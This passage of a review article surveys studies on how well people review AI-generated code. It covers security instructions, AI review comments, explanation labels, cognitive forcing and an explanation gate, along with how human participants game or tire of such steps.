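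Students report something similar. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) describes a course that taught programming with Copilot. By the end, about a quarter of students said they relied on it too much, and about 14% said it hindered their learning of the fundamentals. Each share had been about the same halfway through the course. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students whose reliance on AI grew during a project. Some kept relying on it while suspecting it was wrong, and one said they probably didn't register how often it made mistakes. These accounts show that students are concerned, but they don't show how well those students will review code in five years.

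Cynthia and colleagues predict that peripheral developers who use agents heavily could fail to develop long-term skills, though their data do not measure learning. They suggest that newcomers begin with contributions they write themselves.

The prediction depends on people learning to review mainly by writing code, and the evidence for that is mixed. Writing code clearly helps people understand that particular code, as the mutation experiment showed. But in the assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the more experienced participants were no better at spotting wrong statements about unfamiliar code, which suggests that years of writing code don't teach that skill. Nearly all the participants had presumably learned by writing code, though, so the experiment can't show how someone who had never written code would perform.

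Practice at finding and repairing faults might replace some code writing. Pădurean and colleagues designed their exercise for that purpose. Many students described it as useful practice in understanding and reviewing code, but the researchers did not test whether it made them better reviewers later. Zi and colleagues point out that introductory courses usually teach students to write code before they teach them to read other people's, if they teach reading at all. Some of the weakness they measured may come from this teaching order and might have existed without AI.

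No published study appears to have followed people who learned to program with agents into jobs where they review code. A fair test would give the same flawed code changes to them and to colleagues of similar experience who learned without AI. Colleagues who learned without AI will become harder to find as more students start with these tools.

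## Experiments that try to deepen review

Expertise takes years to build, so researchers have looked for ways to improve a single review. Some methods direct the reviewer's attention, while others explain the code or make people think before they accept it. The largest gains came from an instruction to look for security flaws and from a tool that made novices explain AI-written code before they could use it. None of the experiments tested working developers on an agent's real changes or measured whether the gains lasted beyond the session.

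### An instruction to look for vulnerabilities

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a web service. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The code had two planted security flaws. When a database command failed, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can break quickly.

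The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group received ordinary review instructions. Another also learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had only the seven that applied to this code.

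| Group | Found the logged password | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Of the people who were asked to focus on security, with or without a checklist, 72% found at least one vulnerability, three times the 24% among the others. The paper reports that they were eight times as likely to find one, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

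The checklists added no detectable gain, although the long one included a question about each flaw. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Compared with the instruction alone, the long checklist could have cut the odds of finding the logged password by more than half or nearly quadrupled them.

Participants' knowledge seems to have mattered more than the checklist. Most of those who had only the instruction and missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge or experience to find it. One checklist user even thought MD5 was "a good choice". An instruction can only prompt people to compare code with rules they already know.

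Most of the engineers Bappy and colleagues observed overlooked security problems, even though they had just discussed security in an interview. Talking about security beforehand may therefore help reviewers less than an instruction attached to the review.

The instruction to look for vulnerabilities could also make people overlook ordinary bugs. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code. They also don't report how often people flagged harmless code.

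Reviewers may also improve just by looking twice. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues told participants after a first review that the study was about security, then let them inspect the code again. Many who had missed the vulnerability found it the second time. That design couldn't separate the effect of the hint from that of a second look, whereas the later experiment compared groups that each reviewed the code once.

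### Comments from an AI reviewer

Many reviewers now open a pull request that an AI has already commented on. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how such comments affect the human review. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. They had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, complete 72 reviews. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4 in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but told them was by an AI.

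Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone. But the median reviewer found 50% of the planted problems in both conditions. Two outside developers rated the extra problems that ChatGPT raised as less severe, on average, than the planted ones.

ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42% of the planted problems. If people usually find half of them, and their misses were unrelated to ChatGPT's, the two together should have found about 71%. The shortfall may have occurred because ChatGPT and people found the same easy problems, or because reviewers checked the lines ChatGPT commented on and did little searching of their own.

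The pattern of comments supports anchoring. Together, the unaided reviews commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT. Individual reviews covered about as many lines either way, so the AI's comments mainly made reviewers look in the same places. Two colleagues who both read the same AI review may therefore add less to each other's work than two who haven't.

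The comments didn't save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without AI, 56 with ChatGPT's comments and 57 with the complete review, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants had to read each comment and check it against the code.

The experiment was small, and its estimate for ChatGPT's comments is compatible with anything from half to twice the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better reviewer would come closer to the complete review, whose comments participants nearly always kept. But that review was correct by design, so the result doesn't show whether people would reject a false comment or find a flaw that a strong AI had missed.

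Tufano and colleagues recommend reviewing the code before reading the AI's comments, although they didn't test that order. They also describe an 85-person experiment by Spadini and others in which existing review comments helped people find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Comments seem to help with the problems they point to, and for the same reason they can draw attention away from the rest of the code.

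### Explanations beside the code

*Ivie* (2024) describes an editor add-on that explains Copilot's suggestions as they appear. When Copilot suggests a single line, the add-on puts a short label under each part, such as "Width and height of entire figure" under one setting of a chart. For longer suggestions, it summarises each block in the margin.

The researchers tested Ivie on 32 students, most at master's or doctoral level. Each student used Ivie for one five-minute image-processing task and an AI chat window for another, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each function Copilot had suggested. The researchers hadn't told the students to expect a test of their understanding. The students answered more questions correctly after using Ivie than after using the chat (p < 0.001), and answered faster (p = 0.011).

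Both tools used GPT-3.5. In a sample of 12 sessions, the chat's text contained the correct answers at least as often as Ivie's labels did, but within longer passages. Ivie's advantage therefore seems to have come from putting a few words next to the code they explained.

The questions covered only what a function and its settings do, which is what the labels describe, and not whether the code was wrong. In the online shop, the label "finds the order with this number" would be accurate, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it that the code never checks who owns the order. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers judged 97 of 100 explanations correct, and at that rate a change with 40 labels would contain about one error.

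White and colleagues found that the extra mental effort students showed when reading code with a chatbot continued into the quiz afterwards. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower, although they no longer had the chatbot. Qiao and colleagues cite another experiment, on more complex programming tasks, in which AI assistance didn't improve students' understanding of the code. These results don't contradict the Ivie experiment, because it compared two forms of AI explanation and had no group without an AI explanation.

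Change impact analysis works out what other code a change can affect. It is meant to help reviewers with code outside the diff, which labels on the diff can't do. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hanam and others in which 11 practitioners and students reviewed JavaScript faster and found more bugs with such a tool than without one. For the change that broke the shop's loyalty discount, a similar tool could list the discount code next to the ten-line diff.

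A graph view, which draws a project's files and the connections between them, could serve the same purpose for a whole project built by agents. Hanam's result is only weak evidence for this, because the study had just 11 participants. A reviewer would still have to work out which connections a change had broken.

### Thinking before accepting an answer

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes a person think before accepting a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested it on a task outside programming. The 199 people in the analysis, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them deliberately wrong. Some designs showed the suggestion with an explanation, while the forcing designs added a step, such as a wait during which people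 could form their own answer.

When the AI was wrong, people given only a suggestion and an explanation correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing design and 49% for people without AI. Forcing reduced the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the full decision, which also included choosing the best replacement, people followed the wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

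Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Across all the questions, it made almost no difference, with 57% of ingredients correct compared with 56%. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong but barely changed the total, people must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. A rough calculation gives 67% correct with forcing and 72% without it.

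A gap that small may not be real. If it is, and the figures carried over to code review, forcing would raise total accuracy only while the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI, because letting a serious flaw through usually does more harm than rejecting a sound change.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

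### Explaining code before it goes in

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) applied a similar idea to programming. The 78 participants, who were students and recent graduates of coding courses, were split into three groups of 26. They had up to 90 minutes to build a website for choosing university courses, using a framework they hadn't worked with professionally. One group worked without AI, one could freely use Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the editor Cursor, and one had the same AI behind an "explanation gate".

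The gate blocked any AI-written insertion of two or more lines until the participant had explained it. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Passing required at least a 3, which meant explaining how the parts worked together and why. Answers that only restated the code failed. People who failed received guiding questions and tried again, and they needed 2.4 attempts on average.

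The researcher then switched off the AI and put a bug into each participant's program. The site now showed a course as added without waiting for the database to save it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| Measure | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished website | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
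| Repaired the bug | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate added about 16 minutes and barely affected the finished website. The gap in repairs between the two AI groups was 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 14 to 63), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test favoured the gate, however, because the gate's prompt always asked how the code handled state updates (changes to the data the program keeps track of), and the bug was in a state update. According to one of the sample answers used to calibrate the scoring, the "await" keyword makes the app wait for the database before it updates the list of courses, and the researcher created the bug partly by deleting that keyword. The experiment supports the claim that explaining a mechanism helps people repair it, but the gate might have helped much less with a bug in another part of the program.

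The gate group also spent longer with the code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed. Comparisons with the group that worked without AI are less reliable because its members had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out.

Six people with free use of the AI still repaired the bug. They had asked it to explain its work 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. The six chose to ask, so they may have been more skilled or more curious to begin with.

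An explanation can also pass the gate and still miss a flaw. For the shop's cancellation code, a developer could write that it finds the order by its number and changes the status only if the time limit hasn't passed. That explains cause and effect correctly but doesn't mention who owns the order. Only explanations that discussed edge cases could score a 4 or 5, and the gate didn't require a score that high.

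### How the interventions compare

| Intervention | Step it acts on | Participants | Effect | Extra time | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security instruction (Braz and colleagues) | Reading and judging | 150 people, 62% of them software engineers | 72% found a flaw, compared with 24% | Not compared | During the review |
| Checklist on top of the instruction (Braz and colleagues) | Reading and judging | 117 of the same people | No further gain detected | Not compared | During the review |
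| AI review comments (Tufano and colleagues) | Reading | 29 developers | Half of planted problems found either way | 14 minutes, within chance | During the review |
| Labels beside the code (*Ivie*) | Understanding | 32 students | More questions right than with a chatbot | None, as tasks had a fixed length | Soon after the tasks |
| Cognitive forcing (*To Trust or to Think*) | Judging | 199 people choosing ingredients | Wrong suggestion followed 48% of the time, compared with 64% | Not measured | During the task |
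| Explanation gate (Sankaranarayanan) | Understanding | 78 novices | 62% repaired a bug, compared with 23% | 16 minutes | Same session, without AI |

The two experiments with mostly professional participants used short programs that the researchers had prepared, not changes made by agents. The gate experiment used AI-written code, but its participants were novices checking work they had requested themselves. Sankaranarayanan notes that the gate might only add work for experienced developers. But their greater knowledge could also make a quick explanation more useful, and the experiment can't show which is true.

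None of these interventions deals with the last step, acting on a problem once someone has found it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject a change without stopping it, from an effective gate, which can stop it. The approvals "with one precondition" in Manji's team were advisory in this sense.

### Quizzes, planted defects and routing

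Teams could adapt these ideas, for example by asking reviewers a few comprehension questions before a change can be merged, though the experiments above don't cover this. The gate result makes it plausible, but what it caught would depend on the questions. "What does this function return?" checks whether someone has read the diff. "Who can cancel an order, and what stops everyone else?" would expose the shop's flaw, but whoever writes that question must already have thought of the rule.

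Another approach is to plant harmless test defects in some changes and remove them before merging. This might keep reviewers alert, and it would also measure how much they catch, which ordinary review records can't. Suppose a reviewer finds 30% of the planted defects, and finds real defects in 6% of an agent's changes. The estimated true defect rate is then about 20% (6% ÷ 0.3). If the reviewer starts to skim and finds only 10% of the planted defects and real ones in 2% of changes, the estimate is still 20%. Without the planted defects, the drop from 6% to 2% could look like an improvement in the agent.

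The estimate would be rough because, with 30 planted defects, the reviewer's real detection rate could be from about 17% to 48%, so the agent's defect rate could be from about 12% to 36%. The estimate would also be too low if planted defects were easier to find than real ones. For example, a deliberately reversed condition is probably easier to notice than a missing permission check.

A team could also review the riskiest changes most closely. Jarmak's book, which draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, so that people handle only what machines can't settle. The book reviews existing work rather than reporting a trial, and it describes its suggested starting values as the author's defaults. The team would also need to know which changes are risky, and the ten lines that reordered the shop's order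 history would probably have been classed as low-risk.

Reviewers could instead check the specification or the tests and leave the code to the agent. Either may be much shorter than the diff, and some reviewers already compare code with the prompt. But Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers often accept wrong assertions, so reading tests isn't an easy substitute. A specification can leave out the ownership rule just as a prompt can, although the omission might be easier to notice when the reader has only one sentence to think about.

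### Gaming, annoyance and habituation

People find ways around extra steps. Some participants given a security checklist ignored it or read it only after finishing the review, although the website warned them about unanswered questions. In the gate experiment, 62% of the rejected explanations just repeated the AI's prompt or variable names. Sankaranarayanan describes one participant who gave such answers as gaming the system, and that participant later failed to repair the bug.

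The experiment's software blocked attempts to bypass the gate by editing files directly. It would be harder to stop a developer from asking the agent for an explanation and submitting that. The software recorded only the length of each explanation, so its log can't show who wrote the explanation. Developers at work, with a deadline and a second AI window open, would be more tempted to submit the agent's explanation than participants in a paid two-hour session.

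How much people like an intervention is a poor guide to whether it works. In the group with the gate, 72% called it annoying or an obstacle at first, yet 64% of those who repaired the bug said it was the only reason they knew where to look. In the ingredient experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. A team that kept only the tools its developers enjoyed could discard the ones that help them most. Making review more enjoyable may not improve it either. In an experiment by Khandelwal and others, summarised by Tufano and colleagues, 183 students reviewed programs with or without game-like features, and the features had no effect on the quality of their reviews.

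Still, an annoying step has to be worth the time it takes. The gate's interruptions took a median of 14 minutes per person across six or seven blocks of code, or about two minutes per block. A developer who accepted 20 such blocks a day would spend over 40 minutes explaining them.

The larger uncertainty is whether these interventions would keep working as developers got used to them, because each participant met them only a few times. Testers who approved or refused agents' actions became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. A security reminder on every pull request, or a gate with the same question every time, could lose its effect in the same way. Varying the questions or saving them for high-risk changes might slow that loss.

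Sankaranarayanan suggests adaptive gates that ask less of developers as they show more competence. That makes sense for teaching, where the aim is for learners to manage alone. In review, it would excuse developers from checking a new change because they had understood earlier ones. An agent can still leave out an ownership check when it writes code for someone who has passed every previous gate.
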